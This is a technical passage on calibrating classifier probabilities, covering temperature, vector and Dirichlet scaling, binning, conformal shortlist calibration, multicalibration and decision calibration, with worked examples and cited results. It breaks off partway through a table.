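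Someone with a trained model and a fixed set of held-out data can still run a kernel test or T-Cal, and a rejection is good evidence that the model is miscalibrated. If neither test rejects the model, it may still have calibration errors that vary too irregularly to detect with a sample of that size.

A model that only ever gives a few different probability vectors is much easier to check. For one vector over K outcomes, about K/ε² cases are enough to keep the expected sampling error, summed over outcomes, below ε. If a model with ten outcomes uses 20 vectors equally often, about 20,000 cases are therefore enough for ε = 0.1. But such a model must give the same forecast to many different inputs, which can make its forecasts less sharp.

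## What trained classifiers show, and what recalibration repairs

Common recalibration methods differ mainly in how many parameters they fit to held-out data. Methods with more parameters can correct more kinds of error, but they need more data.

### One number for all the scores

A neural network computes a raw score z for each outcome and makes the outcome's probability proportional to e^z. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by the same number t, the temperature. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The usual choice is the t that minimises the log loss, which is the average of −log(p) over the held-out cases, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred.

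Suppose a network sorts pictures into cat, dog and car. It assigns these classes probabilities of (0.80, 0.16, 0.04) for half of the pictures and (0.16, 0.80, 0.04) for the other half. Its top answer is right 50 per cent of the time when it is "cat" and 70 per cent of the time when it is "dog". Its confidence in the top answer is always 0.80, but its overall accuracy is 0.60.

A temperature of 2 replaces the three probabilities in the first vector with their square roots, 0.894, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum gives (0.60, 0.27, 0.13), and the second vector becomes (0.27, 0.60, 0.13). The average overconfidence is gone, but 0.60 is still 0.1 too high for "cat" and 0.1 too low for "dog". No other temperature would fix both errors, because each one gives both answers the same confidence. Temperature scaling also never changes the order of the outcomes, so accuracy stays the same.

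### One number per outcome, or per pair of outcomes

Vector scaling gives each of the K outcomes its own multiplier and offset, for a total of 2K parameters. An offset multiplies that outcome's probability by a constant factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Applying a factor of 1.6 to "dog" after the temperature of 2 changes the confidence to 0.52 when the top answer is "cat" and 0.70 when it is "dog", close to the true 0.5 and 0.7. The same factor would make "dog" the top answer in the forecast (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), so vector scaling can change the model's answers and its accuracy.

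Matrix scaling computes each new score as a weighted sum of all the old scores plus an offset. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues proposed, does the same with the logarithms of the probabilities, so it also works for models without raw scores, such as decision trees. It is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a family of distributions over probability vectors. If the model's probability vectors for each true class follow a Dirichlet distribution, Bayes' rule gives a map of this form.

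Both methods fit K² + K numbers for K outcomes, or 110 for ten outcomes and 10,100 for 100. The additional numbers can correct confusions between particular pairs of outcomes. For a network that reads house numbers in street photographs, the fitted Dirichlet map raised the probability of class 2 whenever the probability of class 8 was high, and confusions of class 2 for class 8 fell by 26.

Even these maps cannot repair every error. Temperature, vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling would leave the six forecasts that pass all the weaker calibration tests unchanged, however much data there was. Fitting by log loss changes the parameters only if the errors for some outcome do not average to zero or are correlated with the score of some single outcome. In the six forecasts, the errors average to zero at every value of every entry, so the original vectors already have the lowest log loss these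 maps can reach. Only a map that responds to combinations of entries could correct the errors.

### Fourteen networks and two errors

In 2019, Kull and colleagues compared these methods on 14 image networks, fitting each map on 5,000 or 6,000 held-out images. Each network classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), or house numbers. The table gives four of the results. The classwise errors must be sums over the classes, since averages over 100 classes could not exceed 0.02.

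| Network and data | Confidence error before | After temperature scaling | After vector scaling | Classwise error before | After temperature scaling | After vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-110 SD, CIFAR-100 | 0.159 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.375 | 0.203 | 0.170 |
| Wide ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.420 | 0.186 | 0.171 |
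| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 0.212 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.470 | 0.187 | 0.189 |

On LeNet-5, a small early network, temperature scaling removed about two thirds of the confidence error but only a seventh of the classwise error. Across all 14 networks, temperature scaling and vector scaling each had the lower confidence error seven times, but vector scaling had the lower classwise error 11 times. On five networks, temperature scaling did better than vector scaling on the top answer but worse per class.

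Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, pointed out the same reversal in other researchers' results. However, in Kull and colleagues' five networks, temperature scaling's advantage in confidence error was at most about 0.003, which could easily be chance with 10,000 test images. It is safer to conclude that the two methods barely differ in confidence error but often differ in classwise error.

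The gap can be larger outside neural networks. Kull and colleagues also recalibrated a boosted ensemble (a model that combines many simple classifiers) that graded cars from "unacceptable" to "very good". Temperature scaling left its confidence error at 0.14 and raised its classwise error from 0.29 to 0.32. Dirichlet calibration lowered the confidence error to 0.07 and the classwise error to 0.18.

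Larger recalibration maps can overfit when there are many classes. On the Wide ResNet for CIFAR-100, Dirichlet calibration with an ordinary penalty on large weights had a confidence error of 0.135, nine times that of temperature scaling. Penalising only the offsets and the weights that link different classes reduced the confidence error to 0.019, with a classwise error of 0.180.

### How bins and small classes distort the figures

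Kumar and colleagues measured how much calibration error binning can hide on VGG16, an image network that is right 64.3 per cent of the time on ImageNet. They recalibrated its confidence and measured the error on 25,000 images with increasing numbers of bins. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice as large.

A scaling method can output any value between 0 and 1, so no fixed set of bins is sure to reveal its full error. Kumar and colleagues therefore fit a scaling function, divide its outputs into B bins, and replace each output with the average in its bin. The result has only B possible values, so its error can be measured. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the method needs about B + 1/ε² held-out cases for an error of ε, compared with B/ε² for histogram binning. With 100 bins and ε = 0.05, that is 500 cases instead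 of 40,000. In experiments with 100 bins, the method's calibration error was 35 per cent lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 and five times lower on ImageNet.

Small classes distort calibration error in a different way. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* considers 25,000 test images, with 25 for each of 1,000 classes. An accurate classifier gives each class a probability near 1 for about 25 images and near 0 for the other 24,975. The lowest bin then has 999 times the weight of the highest, so the classwise error mainly measures whether tiny probabilities are right. Top-label error has too few cases per class, since 25 images spread over 15 bins average fewer than two per bin.

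The paper concludes that neither measure suits problems with many classes, because high probabilities matter more than low ones. Its point about sample size is sound, but tiny probabilities matter when a rare outcome is very harmful. A hospital worried about one rare disease can check calibration for that class alone, if it has enough cases.

### Correcting only the top answer

The same paper's method for pooling all the classes, called top-versus-all, keeps only each held-out case's confidence and whether the top answer was right.

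Top-versus-all changes the loss used to fit temperature scaling. When the top answer is wrong, the usual log loss depends on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so it lowers the confidence only indirectly. Top-versus-all instead uses −log(1 − confidence), which penalises the confidence directly. The two losses are identical when there are only two outcomes, and the benefit of top-versus-all tends to grow with the number of classes. On ImageNet, it reduced temperature scaling's average confidence error for vision transformers from 4.09 to 2.96 per cent, but it did not improve text models with three classes.

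Histogram binning gave the best results. The table shows confidence errors in per cent, averaged over several models of each family. T5 and RoBERTa are language models, fine-tuned here on MNLI, the three-class task of classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Models and data | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning, class by class | Histogram binning, top-versus-all |
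|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 4.40 | 4.09 | 6.59 | 0.52 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 16.46 | 3.67 | 5.13 | 0.52 |
| Swin, ImageNet | 5.85 | 3.63 | 5.39 | 0.48 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 1.96 | 1.89 | 7.16 | 0.80 |
| T5, MNLI | 7.04 | 2.81 | 2.09 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 9.22 | 5.72 | 1.02 | 0.60 |

Most of the ImageNet networks were underconfident before recalibration, so the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in 2017 does not hold for all networks. The paper gives no classwise errors for these models and says that its method is unlikely to improve them. A top-answer calibration error of 0.5 per cent therefore does not show whether their other probabilities are well calibrated.

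The argument for calibrating only the top answer relies partly on selective prediction, in which a model refuses to answer doubtful cases, but the paper's own results weaken it. They include AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. For one vision transformer on ImageNet, AUROC was 85.5 per cent before recalibration and 85.1 per cent after top-versus-all histogram binning, which gives many cases the same confidence and so cannot rank them against each other. Isotonic regression, which uses the whole probability vector and fits a rising step function to each class's probabilities, raised AUROC from the original 85.5 per cent to 87.2 per cent. However, fitting each class separately can change the model's answers and often lowers accuracy.

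Choosing which cases to refuse requires only a good ranking of the cases by confidence. Confidence in the top answer must also be calibrated when the threshold has to correspond to an error rate, as when a laboratory accepts only results that are 95 per cent likely to be right.

### Calibrating the probability of a shortlist

*Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* covers more of the probability vector because many systems act on a shortlist of outcomes. They add outcomes to the shortlist, starting with the most probable, until the total probability reaches a chosen target. If the target is 0.9, for example, cumulative mass calibration requires the shortlist to contain the actual outcome at least 90% of the time.

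This condition detects some errors that top-answer tests miss. The model that always predicts (0.6, 0.4, 0) when the true frequencies are (0.6, 0, 0.4) needs two outcomes to reach 0.9, but those two include the actual outcome only 60 per cent of the time. The six forecasts still pass, because their two most probable outcomes always total 0.9 and include the actual outcome with frequencies 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, which average 0.9.

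The recalibration method first applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to find a probability threshold such that the set of outcomes above it includes the actual one at least 90 per cent of the time. It then gives each input its own temperature, so that the probabilities in that input's set sum to 0.9. For example, if the forecast is (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) and the set contains the first two outcomes, their probabilities sum to 0.85. The method therefore lowers the temperature to about 0.79, which gives (0.68, 0.22, 0.07, 0.03). The order of the outcomes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

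The guarantee holds only for the chosen target, and only on average over all inputs. The method also removes differences in confidence between highly confident forecasts. If the set contains one outcome, that outcome gets a probability of 0.9 whether the network gave it 0.92 or 0.9999, unless the search reaches its temperature limit.

The paper tested the method on CIFAR-100 and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs in 10,000 classes. The coverage gap in the table is the difference between the target coverage and the share of cases in which the shortlist contained the actual outcome. All figures are in per cent.

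| | CIFAR-100: confidence error | CIFAR-100: coverage gap | iNaturalist: confidence error | iNaturalist: coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 14.17 | 8.09 | 49.73 | 9.61 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.85 | 1.42 | 13.16 | 4.64 |
| Conformal method | 4.26 | 0.33 | 7.45 | 0.18 |

The small coverage gaps are unsurprising, since the method is designed to control coverage. The Brier score is a more independent test because it depends on every probability in the vector. On CIFAR-100, it was about 0.382 for both methods. On iNaturalist, it was 0.327 for the conformal method and 0.357 for temperature scaling, but temperature scaling's results varied widely between random splits of the data.

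### Comparing methods on the whole vector

Researchers can also use the Brier score to compare recalibration methods without measuring full-distribution calibration error, which would take an impractical amount of data. A recalibration map receives only the forecast, so it cannot lower the refinement loss. Any fall in the Brier score must therefore come from a lower calibration loss for the whole forecast vector. The comparison shows which method removes more calibration error, but not how much remains.

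*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in nearly 2,000 experiments on image and tabular data, with models ranging from logistic regression to vision transformers. Structured matrix scaling performed best on multiclass problems. It has as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, but its penalties depend on the number of cases and classes. In 20 image experiments, it beat close to 95 per cent of the competing methods on average, while the uncorrected models beat fewer than 20 per cent. Structured and ordinary vector scaling came next. Ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on temperature scaling, so the additional parameters help only with suitable penalties.

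Class-by-class histogram binning often gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration, although binning methods ranked well on confidence error measured with 15 bins. Berta and colleagues point out that binned error favours binning methods and does not measure any loss of refinement. This helps to explain why histogram binning can look best in one study and poor in another. Top-versus-all histogram binning is a good choice for someone who needs only a reliable error rate for the top answer. For someone who will use the other probabilities, well-penalised matrix or vector scaling is better supported, at least for image and tabular models, since CalArena did not test language models.

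## Multicalibration: groups of inputs and sets of outcomes

Temperature scaling and similar recalibration methods take only the forecast as input. Two patients with the same probability vector get the same correction, even if the model underestimates risk for one kind of patient and overestimates it for the other. All the notions of calibration so far have this limit because they group cases only by forecast, whereas multicalibration also groups them by input.

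*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Suppose half of a community is certain to repay and the other half is certain not to. A lender that gives every member a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on the community, but it treats the members who would repay as riskier than they are. Multicalibration rules this out if the lender's data are enough to identify those members.

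The definition starts from a list of groups, which may overlap. For every group S on the list and every prediction v, it requires

P(Y = 1 | X ∈ S, p(X) = v) = v

In practice, the two sides may differ by a small tolerance α, and the requirement may fail for a fraction α of each group.

Multicalibration is the same as ordinary calibration if the only group is the whole population. If every distinct input is its own group, only the true probabilities satisfy it, and no one could learn those from a realistic amount of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues take a middle course and require calibration on groups defined by a simple rule, such as a small decision tree or a combination of four attributes.

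### Neither refinement implies the other

Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, write the multicalibration error as the largest value of

|E[c(X) × w(p(X)) × (Y − p(X))]|

over a set of group functions c and a set of tests w. This is weighted calibration for a yes-or-no outcome, with an additional factor c that depends on the input. Classwise, subset and full-distribution calibration check more of the forecast vector, while multicalibration checks more groups of inputs. A model can pass a strict test of one kind and fail an easy test of the other, as two models with three outcomes show. Groups A and B each contain half of the cases.

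| Model | Group | Forecast | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) |
| First | B | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Second | A | (0.6, 0.4, 0.0) | (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) |
| Second | B | (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) | (0.8, 0.0, 0.2) |

The first model always predicts the same vector, and the outcomes occur in those proportions overall, so it has full-distribution calibration. But within each group, its probabilities for the first two outcomes are off by 0.2. This is the grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe, and here the groups are known in advance.

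The second model's top answer is right 60 per cent of the time in group A and 80 per cent in group B, which matches its confidence. If the true frequencies are the same for every input within a group, its confidence is correct for every input, so testing its confidence on any other groups would find no error. Yet the model gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs in 40 per cent of cases in A and 20 per cent in B.

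### Find an error, shift the predictions, repeat

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divides each group into cells by prediction level. It searches for a sufficiently large cell where the average outcome differs from the average prediction by more than the tolerance, shifts the predictions in that cell by the difference, and searches again. It stops when no such cell remains.

In this example, patients are older or younger and attend clinic A or clinic B, and the four combinations are equally common. The first row shows their true risks. The model starts by giving everyone the average risk of 0.4. The groups on the list are older patients, younger patients, patients at clinic A and patients at clinic B.

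| Correction | Older, A | Older, B | Younger, A | Younger, B | Mean squared distance from true risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0200 |
| Older at 0.4: add 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0150 |
| Younger at 0.4: subtract 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0100 |
| Clinic A at 0.5: add 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0075 |
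| Clinic B at 0.5: subtract 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0050 |
| Clinic A at 0.3: add 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0025 |
| Clinic B at 0.3: subtract 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Recalibrating each group separately would not work here, because an older patient at clinic B would get a risk of 0.5 as an older patient and 0.3 as a patient of clinic B, when the true risk is 0.4. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) says that this approach does not work for any groups that overlap or are too numerous to list.

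The squared error falls at every step. Suppose a cell contains a share m of all cases, with an average prediction of v and an outcome frequency of u. Adding s to every prediction in the cell changes its average squared error by s² − 2s(u − v). This is lowest at s = u − v, where it equals −(u − v)². Each correction therefore lowers the model's overall squared error by m(u − v)². The first correction in the table applies to half of the patients and closes a gap of 0.1, so it lowers the error by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

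Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. With a tolerance of 0.1, groups that contain at least 10 per cent of all cases, and cells that contain at least 1 per cent of their group, each correction lowers the squared error by at least 0.001 × 0.1² = 0.00001. A model that starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone has a squared error of 0.25, so it needs at most 25,000 corrections if the frequencies are known exactly.

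For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can turn any model into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is at most 6α higher, with the small excess coming from rounding and estimation. If the corrections change the predictions substantially, the new model is more accurate.

The search takes the most computation. Checking the groups one at a time takes time proportional to their number, which is impractical when the groups are defined by all small decision trees over a patient's records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a faster search is possible exactly when a fast algorithm exists for weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance when no rule in the class predicts them perfectly. Researchers believe this task is hard for many rich classes.

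The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. If the true risks in the example were 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, a prediction of 0.4 for everyone would be right on average for older patients, younger patients and both clinics. The algorithm would stop at once, leaving an error of 0.2 for every patient. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) shows that multicalibration over a class of functions brings a model close to the true probabilities if and only if the class meets a weak learning condition. This condition requires that wherever the true probabilities would predict better than a constant, some function in the class does too.

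### The price in data

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a multicalibration error of ε requires about 1/ε³ cases, and that this many are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, that is a million cases for multicalibration and ten thousand for ordinary calibration. This comparison makes ordinary calibration look better than it is, because a forecaster can achieve it by estimating the base rate and predicting it every time.

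The lower bound comes from a simple problem with about 1/ε possible inputs, whose true risks rise in an unknown staircase. A small list of groups is enough to force any multicalibrated model to learn the exact staircase, which takes about 1/ε³ cases. The list in the proof grows as ε shrinks, but only as fast as a power of log(1/ε). With a fixed list, the number of cases needed stays proportional to 1/ε². If there are five groups, for example, one can divide the cases into at most 32 pieces according to the groups they belong to and estimate the frequency in each piece.

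The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needed about 1/ε⁷ cases. Later methods reached 1/ε³, but only with models that randomise their predictions, so two identical patients could receive different predicted risks. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows why randomness is hard to remove. Suppose one input never leads to the event and an equally common one always does. A model predicts 1/3 for the first input two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second. It is perfectly calibrated, but fixing one of these two predictions for each input gives a calibration error of at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth avoid this by restricting the predictions for frequently seen inputs to a narrow range around the observed frequency of the event. Their model gives every input a fixed prediction and still needs only about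 1/ε³ cases.

Their method lists the groups. Okoroafor studies learners that can access the groups only through a standard learning routine, which returns the group that best fits a set of weighted cases. Such a learner needs about d/ε³ cases if the class of groups is rich enough, while a learner that can list the groups needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that the groups can divide in every possible way.

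For some classes of groups, it is harder for a regulator to check someone else's model for multicalibration than to train a multicalibrated one. Okoroafor proves that even approximating a given model's multicalibration error can be NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist, even when the learning routine for the same groups is fast. The difficulty depends on how many different predictions the model makes. With m prediction levels, 2^m calls to the learning routine are enough, which is about a thousand for ten levels but more than 10^30 for a hundred. An auditor can instead measure a stricter error, swap multicalibration, which allows a different group at each prediction level. This takes only 2m calls, and a low value guarantees that the ordinary error is low too.

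Futami and Ishida show that multicalibration can be checked using only confirmed positive cases and unlabelled ones, if the overall share of positives is known. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease, and older patients with a predicted risk of 0.3 make up 10 per cent of all patients and 40 per cent of confirmed cases. Then 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 per cent of all patients are in this group and ill. Dividing by the group's 10 per cent share of patients gives a true risk of 0.4. This assumes that the confirmed cases are typical of everyone who has the disease.

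### Several outcomes in every group

With more than two outcomes, we have to choose how much of the forecast to check in each group. The table shows the number of combinations of group, question and forecast level for 100 groups and ten outcomes. Probabilities are rounded to ten levels in the first three rows and to tenths in the last.

| What must match in every group | Combinations to check |
|---|---|
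| How often the top answer is right | 1,000 |
| How often each outcome occurs | 10,000 |
| How often the outcome falls in each set | 511,000 |
| All outcome frequencies for each probability vector | 9.2 million |

The first two rows are manageable because each extra outcome adds only one yes-or-no question per group. The third row requires much more computing time. Gopalan and colleagues discuss a general algorithm by Dwork and colleagues that needs a number of cases growing only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of questions. With 100 outcomes there are about 6 × 10^29 questions about sets, so there might be enough data, but the computation would take far too long.

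For the last row, the obstacle is the amount of data needed. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* credits Collina and colleagues with the rate of about 1/ε^(d+2) cases for forecasts that consist of d averages. Its own proof, for a related problem, shows where such an exponent comes from. A forecast with d entries allows about (1/ε)^d distinguishable inputs. At each input, the true value has a hidden shift of about ε up or down, which takes about 1/ε² cases to detect. Multiplying the two gives about 1/ε^(d+2), which is 1/ε³ in the yes-or-no case, where d = 1.

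A probability vector over K outcomes has K − 1 free entries, which suggests that the number of cases needed grows as (1/ε)^(K + 1). For ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 cases for three outcomes and 10^11 for ten. With a suitable list of groups, the learner can't succeed by always predicting the base rates, so it has to resolve the whole vector. Checking a given model is no easier, because the list normally includes the whole population, where the exponential lower bound on testing full-distribution calibration already applies.

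Low-degree multicalibration is a combination that needs less computation, because it tests each group using only polynomials of limited degree in the forecast probabilities. The original search took about K^D time for degree D, and Gopalan and colleagues reduced the part that concerns the forecast to time polynomial in both K and D. However, low-degree polynomials can miss errors confined to a narrow range of forecasts.

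### Users with a loss function nobody planned for

Outcome indistinguishability compares real outcomes with outcomes drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. A test takes an input, its forecast and one outcome, and returns a number. The model satisfies the condition if every test in a chosen family gives nearly the same average for both kinds of outcome. Gopalan and Hu explain that multicalibration is equivalent to this condition when the tests use only group membership, the forecast and the outcome. A user can turn a loss function into a test by applying a decision rule to the forecast and recording the resulting loss. If the family contains this test, or can approximate it, the average loss the user calculates from the model's probabilities will be close to the real average loss, even if nobody thought of that loss function during training. For yes-or-no outcomes and a finite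 family, the number of cases required in Noarov and Roth's analysis is proportional to the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by ε².

The omniprediction guarantee covers the quality of decisions as well as the accuracy of loss estimates. An omnipredictor is a single model that does nearly as well as the best rule in a benchmark class for every loss function in a family, even though the best rule may differ between losses. The user only has to convert the probability into an action. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9, so carrying one is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Someone planning an outdoor party can use the same forecast with a different threshold. Multicalibration over groups that match the benchmark class is sufficient but stronger than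 necessary, since Noarov and Roth achieve omniprediction with about 1/ε² cases, multiplied by a measure of how complex the benchmark rules and losses are. The guarantee is relative to the benchmark class, so it is worth little if every rule in that class is poor. With many outcomes, the algorithms that Gopalan and colleagues reviewed in 2024 took exponential resources because they were designed to achieve full-distribution calibration or something similarly strong.

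### Language models' confidence in their answers

A language model's answer is either right or wrong, so multicalibration applies directly to its confidence scores. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) covered eight model families and more than 100 languages, and found that English-centred models such as LLaMA3 were calibrated only in English. A test set mostly in English would hide this unless the results were grouped by language. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, which even an ungrouped test would detect.

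The choice of groups is less obvious within one language. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses the algorithm described above to correct the confidence scores for answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It compares groups based on the question's topic with groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

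Correcting confidence by topic left large errors that cancelled out in the average. Among computer-security questions with a corrected confidence between 70 and 80 per cent, average confidence was 76.1 per cent and accuracy was 74.7 per cent. Accuracy was only 50.0 per cent when the reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6 per cent for the other 53 responses. The percentages imply about 34 responses in the first group, which is a small sample, and this example was selected as an illustration, but chance would rarely produce a gap of 40 points.

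The next table gives results on held-out questions from four benchmarks. The scores are squared errors of a single probability, half the Brier score as Brier defined it.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
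| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of group gave the lowest error on all four benchmarks, 4.5 to 15.0 per cent lower than using topics alone. But ordinary histogram binning accounts for 65 to 86 per cent of the total improvement, so most of the original error was a general bias that could be corrected without groups. On every benchmark except PopQA, adding topics to the reasoning groups gave almost no further improvement.

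Correcting by reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, compared with binning without groups. In all six topics the paper shows, at an initial confidence of 90 to 100 per cent, ungrouped binning gave too high a probability to answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low a probability to the rest. The same correction therefore helped in each topic.

Each of these scores concerns only whether one answer is right. A language model could therefore have perfect scores in every group but wrong probabilities for the alternative answers, like the second model in the example with groups A and B. The corrections also require labelled answers to the kind of questions the model will face. Fedorova and colleagues found that the corrected scores carried over fairly well to other benchmarks when they used reasoning groups, but always worked best on their own benchmark.

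### When ordinary training already delivers it

Running the correction algorithm as a separate step may sometimes be unnecessary. If a trained network made a consistent error on a group that a small network could recognise, a somewhat larger network could include the correction and achieve a lower loss. So a network whose loss is already close to the lowest that somewhat larger networks can reach cannot have many such errors. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) turns this argument into a theorem. However, as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) note in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, the theorem does not determine how complex the protected groups can be, so it cannot be used to show that a particular network is calibrated on a particular group.

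*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found in tests that a single round of loss minimisation often does not produce multicalibration. Fitting an ensemble of small decision trees to the model's output afterwards reliably produced it.

A separate correction uses data that could have improved the original model. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which, on some benchmark tasks, ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than holding back data to correct each group. The two findings are compatible, because a correction is only as accurate as the observed frequency it relies on. In a cell of 100 held-out cases with a true frequency of 0.3, chance typically moves the observed frequency by about 0.05, so correcting a smaller gap is likely to do more harm than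 good. A separate correction is most likely to help with a few large groups that have clear errors on held-out data.

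## Decision calibration: matching the guarantee to the decision

Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if the first of three outcomes occurs and costs its holder a further 1 if the third occurs. A bettor relies on the six forecasts that pass both the top-label and the classwise test, and follows the best response, buying whenever the ticket's expected value under the forecast exceeds its price.

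The ticket's predicted value is the forecast probability of the first outcome minus that of the third. It exceeds the price of 0.45 only for the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where it is 0.5, so the bettor buys only then and expects to gain 0.05 each time. But the true frequencies after that forecast are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the ticket is worth 0.4 on average and the bettor loses an average of 0.05 per purchase.

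A ticket that paid 1 only if the first outcome occurred would have been safe. At a price of 0.55, the bettor would buy it at both forecasts that give the first outcome 0.6. The first outcome occurs 70 per cent of the time after one forecast and 50 per cent after the other, or 60 per cent on average, so the expected gain of 0.05 is correct. The original ticket also depends on the third outcome, to which the two forecasts give different probabilities, and their errors no longer cancel.

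### Two promises to the decision-maker

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed decision calibration to rule out such surprises. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from action a when outcome y occurs, and let δ be a decision rule, which turns each probability vector into an action. Decision calibration requires

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p(X)))]

where Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an imaginary one drawn from the model's own probabilities. The left side is the average loss that a user would calculate from the forecasts, and the right side is the average loss that the user actually suffers. The two must agree for every loss in a stated set, combined with every rule that is the best response to some loss in that set.

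The condition gives the user two guarantees. The first is an accurate estimate of the loss before any outcome is known, which matters to a hospital that learns its patients' true diagnoses late or never. The second is no regret, meaning that the user's own best response does at least as well as the best response to any other loss in the set. This holds because the real loss of the user's response equals its predicted loss, which is no higher than the predicted loss of any of these other responses, and their predicted losses also equal their real losses.

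The definition also covers rules that belong to other losses, because a bettor can estimate their own loss accurately and still have reason for regret. Suppose another ticket pays 1 for the first outcome, costs 1 for the second and sells for 0.55. Its highest predicted value in the six forecasts is 0.5, at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), so the bettor never buys and correctly predicts a gain of zero. But the true frequencies for that forecast are (0.7, 0, 0.3), so buying the ticket would gain 0.15 on average.

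*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if predicted and real losses agree to within ε, the regret is at most 2ε. The predicted loss can be off by up to ε for the decision maker's own rule and by up to ε for the rival rule.

Both promises concern averages over a population, so a software provider can make them to a hospital, but Zhao and colleagues stress that the hospital cannot make them to each patient. The promises also require the loss function to be the same for everyone. If a treatment is riskier for older patients, the loss depends on age as well as on diagnosis, and the guarantee would have to hold within groups of inputs, as in multicalibration.

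Getting the categories right is different from estimating losses accurately. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) illustrates this with a system that predicts which pupils in Wisconsin's public schools will graduate on time and shows school authorities three risk categories. Pupils in the high-risk category did graduate less often than the others, so the label was accurate, but the average predicted probability within a category did not match the category's graduation rate. An official could rely on the categories to decide whom to help first, but whether the forecasts also give the right expected loss from misplaced help depends on the loss function the official adopts.

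### Familiar notions as families of decisions

Zhao and colleagues prove that three existing notions of calibration are each equivalent to decision calibration for a particular set of losses. Each row of the table shows one of these notions on the left and the corresponding decisions on the right.

| Notion | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Name an outcome or abstain. A wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining has a fixed cost. |
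| Classwise calibration | For one outcome at a time, declare it present, declare it absent or defer. False positives and false negatives may have different costs. |
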